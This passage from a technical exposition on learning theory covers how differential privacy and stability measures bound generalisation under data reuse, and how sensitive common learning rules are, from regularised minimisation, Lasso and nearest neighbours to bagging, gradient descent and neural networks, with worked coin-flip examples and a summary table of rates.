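| Privacy, by $e^\varepsilon-1$ | 0.105 |
| Privacy, by $(e^\varepsilon-1)/2$ | 0.053 |
| Exact total variation distance between outputs for neighbouring counts | 0.0488 |
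| The same distance, averaged over random replacements | 0.0244 |
| True expected gap of the noisy vote | 0.0175 |
| True expected gap of the vote without noise | 0.0398 |

No rule trained on 101 coin flips, including the vote without noise, can have a gap above 0.0398 on average, so the privacy bound of 0.053 is uninformative here. Most of its excess over the noisy vote's true gap comes from treating every replacement as if it changed the count. A new flip equals the old one half the time, and allowing for this halves the limit from 0.0488 to 0.0244. The privacy bound is more useful for rich data, because it stays at 0.053 even for continuous examples, where an unrestricted rule can have a gap of 1.

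On fair flips, the noise reverses the vote in 35% of runs and raises the expected training error from 0.460 to 0.483, but the population risk stays at 1/2. On a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the noise makes the vote pick the wrong side in 20.5% of runs instead of 2.1%, which raises the population risk from 0.404 to 0.441. With 1,001 flips of that coin and the same noise, the vote picks the wrong side less than once in 10,000 runs.

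### Using the same data more than once

Data reuse is the strongest reason to accept this noise. Suppose 10,000 people each have a label and 1,001 features, all of them independent fair coin flips. An analyst asks, one feature at a time, how often the feature and the label agree in the sample. The true rate of agreement is 1/2 for every feature. The questions do not depend on the data, so by Hoeffding's inequality all 1,001 errors are below 0.023 for 95% of samples.

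The analyst then builds a classifier in which each feature votes in the direction that agreed with the label more often. This amounts to applying the majority rule 1,001 times. The classifier is right about 60% of the time on the sample but 50% on new people. One question that depends on earlier answers has produced an error of 0.1. If each answer had included normal noise with standard deviation 0.02, the classifier's accuracy on the sample would have been about 52%.

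Bassily and colleagues give general rates for the number of examples needed to answer $k$ questions about averages to within $\alpha$. An analyst who fixes the questions in advance needs on the order of $\ln k/\alpha^2$. If later questions may depend on earlier answers, answering with raw sample averages takes about $k/\alpha^2$ examples, no better than using fresh data for every question. Adding noise reduces this to about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and co-authors, in the earlier work that introduced differential privacy to this problem, reached $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$, also by adding noise.

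Noise works here because the privacy losses of successive analyses add up predictably, even if each analysis depends on earlier results. One hundred analyses that are each 0.01-TV-stable are together only 1-TV-stable, which guarantees nothing. But if each is 0.01-KL-stable, together they are 0.1-KL-stable, because the KL stability parameter grows like $\sqrt k$ over $k$ analyses. The privacy loss in differential privacy also grows roughly like $\sqrt k$, if $\delta$ is allowed to increase slightly.

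Average-case measures can fail when a sample is reused. In the block construction described earlier, the division and the bit that gives the training error each have a variational information $J$ of almost zero, but together they have a $J$ of about 1/2. Alabdulmohsin's chain rule bounds the $J$ of two outputs together by the $J$ of the first plus the $J$ of the second *given the first*. Here the second term is large, even though the bit alone reveals almost nothing. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits the effect of an example for every sample and every earlier output.

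### The transfer theorem

A small expected gap still allows large gaps on individual samples. The *transfer theorem* of Bassily and colleagues rules these out for private procedures. It considers a procedure that answers a series of adaptively chosen questions about averages of functions between 0 and 1. Suppose that

- with probability at least $1-\alpha\beta/16$, every answer is within $\alpha/8$ of the sample average, and
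- the whole exchange is differentially private with $\varepsilon=\alpha/64$ and $\delta=\alpha\beta/32$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\alpha$ of the population average.

The proof, by contradiction, assumes that some answer is wrong by more than $\alpha$ with probability above $\beta$. It considers running the whole exchange on $T\approx1/\beta$ independent samples. A hypothetical *monitor* with access to the true distribution examines all the runs and returns the question with the worst answer, together with the number of its sample. There is at least an even chance that one of the runs contains an error above $\alpha$. Since the answers are close to the sample averages, the selected question's sample average must differ from its population average by at least $\alpha/4$ in expectation, after the monitor adjusts the sign.

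But the monitor is itself private, because replacing one example affects only one of the $T$ runs and the monitor only processes their results. The argument for the expected gap extends to a private procedure that sees $T$ samples and selects a question and a sample, and it limits the expected difference to about $e^\varepsilon-1+T\delta$. (Bassily and colleagues allow twice this, to cover more general questions.) With the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above, the difference is at most $\alpha/8$, which contradicts the lower bound of $\alpha/4$.

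In this bound, $T$ multiplies $\delta$ but not $\varepsilon$. Under TV-stability, $T$ would multiply the whole parameter, so the monitor could not examine many runs.

A second version needs no assumption about accurate answers and applies directly to learning rules. If a rule is differentially private with $\varepsilon<1/3$ and $0<\delta<\varepsilon/4$, and $n\ge\ln(4\varepsilon/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, then for any loss between 0 and 1

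$$\Pr\big[|\mathrm{gap}|\ge18\,\varepsilon\big]<\frac\delta\varepsilon.$$

Here the monitor must use the samples to identify which run overfitted, so it selects a run at random, with probabilities that are higher for larger gaps but depend little on any one example. Feldman and Vondrak later adapted this technique to uniform stability.

A rule that is private with $\delta=0$ also satisfies the definition for every positive $\delta$. Choosing $\delta=4\varepsilon e^{-\varepsilon^2n}$ makes the failure probability $4e^{-\varepsilon^2n}$, provided this is below 1/4. With 100,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gap stays below 0.18 in all but about 2 runs in 10,000. The theorem doesn't give a useful bound for the noisy majority rule, because the bound on the gap would be $18\varepsilon=1.8$, and 101 flips are too few to meet the theorem's condition.

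Bassily and colleagues also show that the failure probability $\delta/\varepsilon$ has the right order. Suppose a rule splits a sample of continuous data into $1/\alpha$ blocks and publishes each block in full with probability $\delta$. This rule is $(0,\delta)$-differentially private. If the loss is 0 on published points and 1 everywhere else, the gap is at least $\alpha$ whenever the rule publishes a block, which has probability at least $\delta/(2\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$, for example, the rule publishes at least one of the ten blocks in about 1% of runs. Setting $\alpha=\varepsilon$ matches the theorem up to constant factors.

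TV- and KL-stability give weaker guarantees than differential privacy. If a procedure is $\alpha/4$-TV-stable over the whole exchange and its largest error on the sample is at most $\alpha/2$ on average, then its largest error on the population is at most $\alpha$ on average. The tails of the population error may shrink only polynomially, whereas those of a private procedure with $\delta=0$ shrink exponentially. For example, a rule that memorises its data in 1% of runs and ignores them otherwise is 0.01-TV-stable, yet the gap between its sample and population errors can be large in 1% of runs, however many examples it has. KL-stability has the same weakness in its tails, but its parameter grows more slowly than that of TV-stability when data are reused, so it is more useful for long series of analyses.

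### Later analyses of data reuse

The rate $\sqrt k$ cannot be improved in the worst case, so later work has concentrated on constants. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, replaced the monitor with a simpler thought experiment. After the procedure has given all its answers, a new data set is drawn from the distribution of the sample *given those answers*. The new data set and the answers have the same joint distribution as the old data set and the answers, so the answers must be close to the new sample averages too. Since the answers are already fixed when the new data set is drawn, they must also be close to the mean of the redrawn averages.

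Privacy supplies the remaining step. Let $D_h$ again be the distribution of a randomly chosen training example given the output $h$. With $\delta=0$, Bayes' rule gives $D_h(z)\le e^\varepsilon D(z)$ for every output and every example, so $D_h$ is close to $D$ every time, whereas a small $J$ guarantees this only on average over outputs. The mean of the redrawn averages is therefore within $e^\varepsilon-1$ of the population value. Altogether, suppose the answers are within $\alpha$ of the sample averages with probability at least $1-\beta$. Then for any positive $c$ and $d$,

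$$\Pr\big[\text{some error exceeds }\alpha+e^\varepsilon-1+c+2d\big]\le\frac\beta c+\frac\delta d.$$

For a final error of 0.1, the theorem of Bassily and colleagues requires $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0016. The new theorem allows $\varepsilon=0.04$ with answers within 0.04 of the sample averages, if $\beta$ and $\delta$ are small enough. Adding noise therefore becomes competitive with splitting the data into a fresh part for each question at far fewer questions. By Jung and colleagues' formula for normal noise and Hoeffding's inequality for the fresh parts, the two methods break even at about 300 questions, where both need about 140,000 examples to keep errors below 0.1 with 95% confidence. For 10,000 questions, noise needs about 0.9 million examples and splitting about 6.4 million.

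*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that the best method depends largely on the number of *rounds* of adaptivity, as well as on the number of questions. The number of rounds is the length of the longest chain of questions in which each depends on the answer before it. The analyst with 1,001 features used only two rounds. Adding normally distributed noise suits analyses with many rounds, while splitting the data or using more specialised methods can do better when there are few. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) extends the guarantees to data sets that grow during the analysis.

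### Equivalent problems, different rules

Differential privacy is closely related to several other definitions, including *replicability*. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule as $\rho$-replicable if, for every data distribution, two runs with the same seed on independent samples return exactly the same output with probability at least $1-\rho$. The two samples can differ in every example, whereas differential privacy compares samples that differ in only one. But the privacy guarantee must hold for every possible sample, not just for randomly drawn ones.

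A rule can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. The count of heads with Laplace noise is private with $\varepsilon=0.1$, but two runs with the same noise agree only if the two samples have the same number of heads, which happens 5.6% of the time for 101 fair flips. A second rule uses its seed to draw a threshold uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, and predicts heads if the share of heads exceeds it. Two runs with the same seed agree 86% of the time on samples of 101 fair flips. But the rule never predicts heads from a sample with 30 heads and sometimes does from one with 31, so it is not private with $\delta=0$ for any finite $\varepsilon$.

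The equivalence results concern hypothesis classes rather than individual learning rules. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, call two definitions *weakly equivalent* if the same hypothesis classes are learnable under both, possibly by different rules. They collect proofs that privacy with a small $\delta$ is weakly equivalent to conditions on KL divergence and mutual information. If the set of possible inputs is countable, it is also weakly equivalent to replicability and to a form of TV-stability that compares the output with a reference distribution instead of with the output on a neighbouring sample. Privacy with $\delta=0$ belongs to a separate family, in which the reference distribution cannot depend on the data distribution.

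Bun and colleagues show how to convert replicable rules into private ones and private rules into replicable ones. The first conversion runs a replicable rule several times on separate samples with the same seed. Most runs return the same hypothesis, and a private vote can select it because one changed example affects only one run. The second conversion starts from a private rule with suitable parameters, which has nearly the same output distribution on most samples from a given source. Correlated sampling then uses a shared seed to draw from two such distributions so that the results usually coincide. This second conversion assumes a finite set of outputs and needs nearly the square of the original number of examples.

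Some problems require the extra data. Estimating the biases of $d$ coins to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $\ln d$ examples without any stability requirement. Up to logarithmic factors, it takes $\sqrt d$ with privacy and at least $d$ with replicability.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some tasks also have a fast private rule but no fast replicable one. In an example from Bun and colleagues, the data are many encryptions of the same secret bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private rule can pick one at random and re-encrypt it without learning the bit. A fast replicable rule would usually output one fixed encryption when the bit is 0 and another when it is 1, so comparing its output with these two would reveal the bit and break the encryption.

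It is unclear how much this limits ordinary learning. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, found the first fast replicable rule for parities, where the label records whether an unknown subset of yes-or-no features contains an odd number of yeses. Fast private rules for this problem already existed, but earlier fast replicable rules covered only easier problems or restricted data distributions. The new rule requires labels without errors. Its existence also implies, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast, general method for converting replicable rules into private ones with $\delta=0$ can preserve how the sample size depends on the failure probability.

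## How sensitive common learning rules are

The bounds on the generalisation gap require the sensitivity of a learning rule, which a short calculation gives for many practical rules. Sensitivity depends largely on what the rule does when several hypotheses fit the data about equally well. A rule that must pick one of them can switch to another when a single training example is replaced, whereas the output of a rule that combines them hardly changes.

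### Regularised risk minimisation

Many methods, including support vector machines, choose a parameter vector $w$ by minimising the training error plus a penalty on long vectors:

$$F_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w,Z_i)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2.$$

Suppose the loss is convex in $w$ and $L$-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The penalty makes $F_S$ strongly convex, so moving a distance $d$ from its minimiser raises $F_S$ by at least $\lambda d^2/2$.

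Let $w$ minimise $F_S$ and let $w'$ minimise $F_{S'}$, where $S'$ has $Z_i'$ in place of $Z_i$. With $d=\|w-w'\|$,

$$F_S(w')-F_S(w)\ge\frac\lambda2d^2,\qquad F_{S'}(w)-F_{S'}(w')\ge\frac\lambda2d^2.$$

Add the two inequalities. The penalties and the losses on the $n-1$ shared examples cancel, which leaves

$$\lambda d^2\le\frac1n\Big[\ell(w',Z_i)-\ell(w,Z_i)+\ell(w,Z_i')-\ell(w',Z_i')\Big]\le\frac{2Ld}{n}.$$

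Hence the minimiser moves by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, and the loss at any test point changes by at most

$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The constant is half the earlier one for strongly convex losses, because this argument uses the curvature of both objectives. The bound does not depend on the dimension of $w$, and the loss may have kinks. With $L=1$ and 10,000 examples, $\gamma$ is at most 0.002 for $\lambda=0.1$ and at most 0.02 for $\lambda=0.01$. Elisseeff and colleagues give the rate as $1/\lambda$, without $n$, because they add the penalty to the sum of the losses instead of the average.

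The bound can be exact, as the coin flips show. Heads count as $+1$ and tails as $-1$, and a rule predicts heads with probability $(1+w)/2$, where $w$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Its expected 0-1 loss on a flip $z$ is $(1-wz)/2$, so $L=1/2$. If $m$ is the average of the 101 flips, the regularised minimiser is $w=m/(2\lambda)$, cut off at $\pm1$. At $\lambda=1/2$, the rule predicts heads with probability equal to the share of heads, and $\gamma=1/101$. At $\lambda=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 0.0495 and the expected gap on fair flips is about 0.024. When $\lambda$ is 1/202 or less, the cut-off always applies, so the rule is the majority rule and $\gamma=1$. The formula gives the exact value in all three cases.

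A larger $\lambda$ also fits the data less well. If the best vector has length at most $B$, the penalty costs at most $\lambda B^2/2$, so the expected excess risk is at most

$$\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda B^2}{2}.$$

The sum is smallest at $\lambda=2L/(B\sqrt n)$, where it equals $2LB/\sqrt n$ and the sensitivity bound is $LB/\sqrt n$. The sensitivities of order $1/\sqrt n$ mentioned earlier come from this choice of $\lambda$.

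### Exact minimisation and sparse selection

Minimising the training error over a finite list of classifiers involves no curvature. Two classifiers can have training errors that differ by $1/n$ and still disagree on half of all inputs, and replacing one training example can then reverse which has the lower error. As noted earlier, such a rule has $\gamma=1$ unless it always returns the same classifier.

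A switch may be very rare on random samples. Suppose the list has two classifiers whose risks differ by 0.05. Replacing one example changes the difference between their training errors by at most $2/n$, so it can reverse their order only if the training errors were already within $2/n$ of each other. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a small difference to about 4 in a million.

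Sparse methods have a similar weakness, although they choose among continuous weights. The Lasso is a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that the Lasso's uniform stability can be as bad as its largest possible loss on a test point labelled zero, and that more data does not improve this.

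The proof duplicates every feature, so the Lasso can put its weight on either copy without changing the objective. A small version has 9,999 examples, each with the features $(1,1)$ and the label 1. With the squared loss halved and a penalty of 0.1, any two non-negative weights that sum to 0.9 are optimal. Suppose the Lasso puts all the weight on the second copy, so that it predicts 0.9 at the point $(0,1)$. If one example with features $(0,1)$ and label 0 is added, moving all the weight to the first copy fits it perfectly and barely changes the rest of the objective, so the prediction at $(0,1)$ falls to 0. If the Lasso instead starts with all the weight on the first copy, adding an example at $(1,0)$ with label 0 has the same effect there.

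Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, divides the weight evenly between the copies. With $\lambda=0.1$, adding the same example changes its prediction at $(0,1)$ by only 0.00025, from 0.4762 to 0.4759.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the argument to sparse methods in general and concludes that a designer has to trade sparsity against stability. However, the conflict concerns the worst sample, and exact copies of features are an extreme case. *Robust Regression and Lasso* also proves that the Lasso's error converges to that of the best linear predictor if the penalty shrinks slowly enough.

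### Nearest neighbours

A vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours depends on only $k$ of the $n$ examples at any test point. For a fresh test point, each example is equally likely to be one of them, so deleting an example changes the set of neighbours with probability $k/n$. Replacing an example can also bring a new neighbour into the set, so the probability of a change is then at most $2k/n$. The only assumption about the data is that ties in distance are negligible.

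The prediction can stay the same when a voter changes. If $k=101$ and the labels are coin flips, swapping one voter for another is the same as replacing one flip in the majority rule, so it changes the prediction with probability 0.0398. With 10,000 examples, a replacement changes the voters at a fresh point with probability at most 0.0202, so it changes the prediction there with probability at most $0.0202\times0.0398\approx0.0008$.

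The generalisation gap depends on sensitivity at the training point being replaced. Every training point is its own nearest neighbour, so replacing it always changes which labels are counted at its position. With coin-flip labels, the average replace-one sensitivity there is $1/2$ for $k=1$ and 0.0398 for $k=101$, whatever the sample size, and it falls roughly like $0.4/\sqrt k$. A larger $k$ therefore reduces overfitting, even though it raises the bound of $2k/n$ on sensitivity at fresh points. Uniform stability is 1 for every odd $k$, because in some samples a single label decides the vote.

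### Bagging

*Bagging* trains the same rule on many random resamples of the data and averages the resulting hypotheses. Each resample draws $n$ examples with replacement, so it contains any given example with probability about 0.632. Replacing an example has no effect on the hypotheses whose resamples omit it.

Elisseeff and colleagues bound the sensitivity of a bagged rule trained on $n$ examples by about $0.632\,\gamma_{0.632n}$, where $\gamma_m$ is the sensitivity of the original rule on $m$ examples. The bound requires that the loss change no faster than the prediction, and their proof assumes that the original rule counts repeated examples only once.

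Whether this is an improvement depends on how quickly $\gamma_m$ falls as $m$ grows. If $\gamma_m=C/m$, as for nearest neighbours, the two factors cancel, the bound is still $C/n$, and bagging brings no benefit. For support vector regression with a fixed penalty added to the summed loss, bagging lowers the bound from $1/\lambda$ to $0.632/\lambda$. The whole gain comes from stronger regularisation, because the same penalty has more weight relative to a loss summed over fewer examples.

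*Subbagging* draws only $p$ examples for each subsample, without replacement, and its uniform stability is at most $\gamma_p\,p/n$. Even a rule with the worst possible $\gamma_p=1$ becomes 0.01-stable with $p=100$ and $n=10{,}000$. In the coin-flip example, subbagging takes a majority vote within each of many random subsamples of 11 flips, then predicts heads with probability equal to the share of subsamples in which heads wins. Each flip is in about 11 of every 101 subsamples, and in the worst sample it decides the vote in 26% of the subsamples that contain it. The uniform stability is therefore 0.028, compared with 1 for a single vote over all 101 flips.

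This stability comes with lower accuracy. On a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the subbagged rule errs on 44.9% of new flips and the majority rule on 40.4%. Rounding the averaged votes to a single prediction would bring $\gamma$ back to 1. Elisseeff and colleagues note that their bounds do not show that bagging improves performance.

### Added noise

Noise helps when the goal is a stable output distribution. Regularised minimisation is deterministic, so even a tiny movement of its minimiser gives a total variation distance of 1. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter changes this. If a replacement moves the minimiser by at most $\Delta=2L/(\lambda n)$, then

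$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}.$$

With $L=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 10,000 examples, $\Delta$ is 0.002. Adding noise with $\sigma=0.01$ then limits the total variation distance to 0.1, so the expected gap is at most 0.1 for every loss between 0 and 1. The noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 1 in 10,000 dimensions, where it may obscure what the rule has learnt. Without noise, regularisation already limits the expected gap to 0.002, but only for the original loss.

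Instead of always taking the minimiser from a finite list $F$ of classifiers, a rule can return $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon nR_S(h)/2}$. Replacing one example changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The rule is therefore differentially private with $\delta=0$, and its expected gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Its expected training error exceeds the minimum by at most $2\ln|F|/(\varepsilon n)$. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.05$, these bounds are 0.025 and 0.028. Randomising thus stabilises a rule whose uniform stability was 1, with a modest loss of accuracy.

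### Gradient descent on smooth convex losses

Stochastic gradient descent never solves the minimisation exactly. At step $t$ it picks a training example at random, in position $i_t$, and moves a little way downhill on that example's loss:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla\ell(w_t,Z_{i_t}).$$

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) compares two runs with the same starting point and seed on neighbouring samples. Let $d_t$ be the distance between their parameter vectors after $t$ steps.

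With probability $1-1/n$ a step uses an example that both samples share. Suppose the loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If $g$ is the difference between the gradients at the two vectors, these assumptions imply $\langle w_t-w_t',g\rangle\ge\|g\|^2/\beta$. Expanding the square then gives

$$d_{t+1}^2\le d_t^2-\alpha_t\Big(\frac2\beta-\alpha_t\Big)\|g\|^2,$$

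so the runs do not move apart as long as $\alpha_t\le2/\beta$. With probability $1/n$ the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\alpha_tL$, possibly in opposite directions, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. Averaging the two cases and adding up all $T$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,d_T\le\frac{2L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t,\qquad\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

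With $L=1$, 10,000 examples and steps of 0.01, the bound on $\gamma$ is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. The sum of the step sizes plays the same role here as $1/\lambda$ does in the bound for regularised minimisation, so stopping early limits $\gamma$ much as a penalty would. With constant steps, returning the average of all the vectors produced during training, instead of the last one, halves the bound.

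If the loss is also $\lambda$-strongly convex, each shared step with $\alpha\le1/\beta$ shrinks the distance by a factor of $1-\alpha\lambda$. Earlier differences therefore shrink as training continues, and $\gamma\le2L^2/(\lambda n)$ however long it lasts, which is the same bound as for the exact minimiser. The bound requires the parameters to stay in a bounded region, because a strongly convex function becomes arbitrarily steep far from its minimum.

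### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss of support vector machines is convex but not smooth. Its slope jumps at a kink, so a gradient step on the same example can push two training runs apart if they lie on opposite sides of the kink. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this increases sensitivity to a single training example.

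Convexity still ensures that, to first order, a shared step does not increase the distance. What remains is the square of the difference between the two moves, which is at most $4L^2\eta^2$ for steps of size $\eta$. The squared distance can therefore grow by this amount at every step, so after $T$ steps the distance itself is at most of order $L\eta\sqrt T$. Together with the steps that use the replaced example, this gives

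$$\mathbb{E}\,d_T\le2L\eta\sqrt T+\frac{4L\eta T}{n}.$$

The first term does not shrink with $n$ when $\eta$ and $T$ are fixed. With $L=1$, $n=T=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is 2.04. If the parameters must stay in a ball of radius 1, any two parameter vectors are already at most 2 apart, so the bound gives no information.

The extra growth does occur, at least in high dimensions. Bassily and colleagues build a loss from the maximum of several linear functions, and a single example adds a small linear term. When the run starts at the origin, this term puts it on a path where every step is at right angles to its current position, so its distance from the origin grows like $\eta\sqrt T$. With the step size above, this construction needs 10,000 dimensions.

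Smaller steps and longer training bring the sensitivity down. With $\eta=2.5\times10^{-7}$ and $T=n^2=10^8$, the bound is 0.015 and the expected excess risk has the optimal order $1/\sqrt n$. This takes 10,000 passes through the data, and the bound cannot give the optimal order for any step-size schedule with fewer than order $n^2$ steps. Classical theory, which does not use stability, gives the same order of excess risk after one pass with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the empty bound at that step size is not evidence of poor learning.

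Bassily and colleagues also use their analysis to design a differentially private method. It adds noise to each of about $n^2$ steps, and its excess risk is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n},$$

which is optimal for private rules. The second term is the price of the noise, and again it grows with the dimension.

### Non-convex losses

If the loss is smooth but not convex, updates on shared examples can drive the two runs apart, because runs on either side of a ridge go down different slopes. Smoothness only limits the growth in the distance between them to a factor of $1+\alpha_t\beta$ per step, and these factors multiply. With $\beta=1$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, their product exceeds $10^{43}$.

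Hardt and colleagues keep the product under control with steps that shrink like $c/t$, whose sum grows only like $c\ln T$. They also use the fact that a run may take a long time to meet the replaced example. The chance that this happens in the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and until then the two runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are already small. For a loss between 0 and 1,

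$$\gamma\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2L^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac T{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

Choosing $t_0$ to balance the terms gives a bound of order

$$\frac{T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}}{n}.$$

For $L=\beta=c=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.089 after ten. It is very sensitive to $\beta$, rising to 0.51 after one pass and above 4 after ten when $\beta=10$. The schedule is also slow, since steps of size $1/t$ add up to 9.8 over the first pass and only 2.3 over the next nine combined.

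Several common training techniques improve these bounds. Weight decay at rate $\mu$, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, replaces $\beta$ by $\beta-\mu$. Gradient clipping caps the length of each step, and dropout, which sets random parts of the gradient to zero, shortens it on average. Hardt and colleagues treat both as a reduction of $L$. But one of the two factors of $L$ in $L^2$ converts distance between parameters into a change in loss, and shorter steps do not change that factor.

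### Gradient methods without a limit on the slope

The squared loss has no finite $L$ when the parameters are unbounded, so these bounds do not apply to it. The squared version of on-average parameter stability avoids the problem. Suppose a rule satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$, and the loss is $\beta$-smooth and never negative. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Learning Theory of the SVRG*, use an inequality with a free parameter, and with the best choice of that parameter it becomes

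$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{2\beta\,\mathbb{E}R_S(A(S))}+\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}2.$$

The average training error now replaces $L$. If the rule fits its sample perfectly, only the term $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ remains. For the average of 101 fair coin flips under the squared loss, the formula gives 0.0070, and the true expected gap is 0.0050. The formula also works for normally distributed data.

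A $\beta$-smooth, non-negative loss satisfies $\|\nabla\ell\|^2\le2\beta\ell$, so an example that the current parameters already fit well produces only a short gradient step. Replacing that example changes the step little unless the new one fits badly. Gradient methods that quickly reach a low training error can therefore be less sensitive than the bounds with $L$ suggest.

Lei and colleagues apply this to *variance-reduced* methods. Ordinary stochastic gradient steps are noisy, because one example represents the whole sample. The stochastic variance-reduced gradient method (SVRG) occasionally computes the full gradient at a reference point $u$ and then uses steps in the direction

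$$\nabla\ell(w,Z_i)-\nabla\ell(u,Z_i)+\nabla R_S(u).$$

The replaced example now affects every step through the full gradient, so the division into shared and unshared steps no longer works. Lei and colleagues treat each step as an ordinary gradient step plus a correction that averages zero. They track the distance between the two runs together with the difference between their gradients at the reference points.

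The analysis of SVRG assumes that the loss is non-negative, convex and smooth and that the steps are at most $1/(2\beta)$. The resulting sensitivity depends on the training errors during the run. With suitable settings, the expected excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/(\lambda n)$ up to logarithms for strongly convex losses, and both orders are optimal. The same results hold for SAGA, a related method that stores a past gradient for each example. Earlier work either did not account for how SVRG operates or required a finite $L$ and impractically small steps.

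### Neural networks

Real network training breaks most of these assumptions. The loss is not convex in the weights. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink, so no finite $\beta$ exists. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, so the slope grows with the weights and has no overall limit $L$ unless the weights are bounded. Training also usually makes many passes over the data, with steps that shrink much more slowly than $1/t$.

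The step sizes are probably the most costly violation, given how quickly the factors $1+\alpha_t\beta$ multiply. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, relax this condition for networks whose output is multiplied by $c^H$ when all weights are multiplied by $c$. Such a network classifies an input by the sign of its output, so the length of the weight vector is irrelevant and only its direction counts. For the direction, a step of size $\eta_t$ has an effective size of

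$$\eta_t\|w_t\|^{H-2}.$$

For $H=3$, if the weights shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ move the direction only as much as steps of order $1/t$ would. The earlier argument then applies to the direction and gives a bound of the same form, $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$ for a constant $m$. Networks with ReLU layers qualify if all but the last three layers are normalised, and approximate smoothness is enough.

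The result depends on a loss that is zero for a correct prediction and otherwise equals the size of the output. This loss makes the weights shrink. Ma and colleagues also assume that the labels are noisy and that the training loss, measured at weights of length 1, never falls below half the lowest achievable population loss. The theorem covers slower step decay, but it doesn't cover networks that memorise noisy labels, because they violate this last assumption. Those networks must also have a large generalisation gap, since their training loss is less than half of what any such network can achieve on new data.

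Some other analyses allow constant step sizes under a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which keeps the gradient large whenever the training error is above its minimum. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) studies a method that rescales each gradient step using an estimate of the curvature. With suitable damping and step sizes, the method is uniformly stable for very wide networks with smooth activations, provided that the network responds differently enough to different training inputs. The bound improves as the network gets wider, unlike bounds based on the number of parameters. But the proof applies only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and it does not cover ReLU networks.

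None of these violations implies that a trained network is sensitive to single examples. They only remove the guarantee that it is not.

### Rates and assumptions

In the table, $L$ is an upper bound on the slope of the loss, $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss, $\lambda$ is either its strong convexity or the weight of the penalty, and $T$ is the number of steps.

| Learning rule | Sensitivity measure | Rate | Main assumptions |
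|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised risk minimisation | uniform stability | $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ | convex Lipschitz loss |
| Training-error minimiser over a finite list of classifiers | uniform stability | 1 | deterministic, not constant, 0-1 loss |
| Random choice from a finite list, weights $e^{-\varepsilon nR_S(h)/2}$ | differential privacy | $\varepsilon$, with $\delta=0$ | loss between 0 and 1 |
| Lasso | uniform stability | does not shrink with $n$ | data may contain duplicated features |
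| Vote among $k$ nearest neighbours | hypothesis stability, by replacement | at most $2k/n$ | negligible ties in distance |
| The same vote | average replace-one sensitivity | about $0.4/\sqrt k$ | coin-flip labels, odd $k$ |
| Subbagging with $p$ examples per subsample | uniform stability | $\gamma_p\,p/n$ | loss changes no faster than the averaged prediction |
| Stochastic gradient descent, smooth convex loss | uniform stability | $\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_t\alpha_t$ | Lipschitz loss, steps at most $2/\beta$ |
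| Stochastic gradient descent, smooth and strongly convex loss | uniform stability | $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ | bounded parameters, constant step of at most $1/\beta$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent, non-smooth convex loss | uniform stability | order $L^2(\eta\sqrt T+\eta T/n)$ | Lipschitz loss, constant step $\eta$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent, smooth non-convex loss | uniform stability | order $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$ | Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, steps at most $c/t$ |
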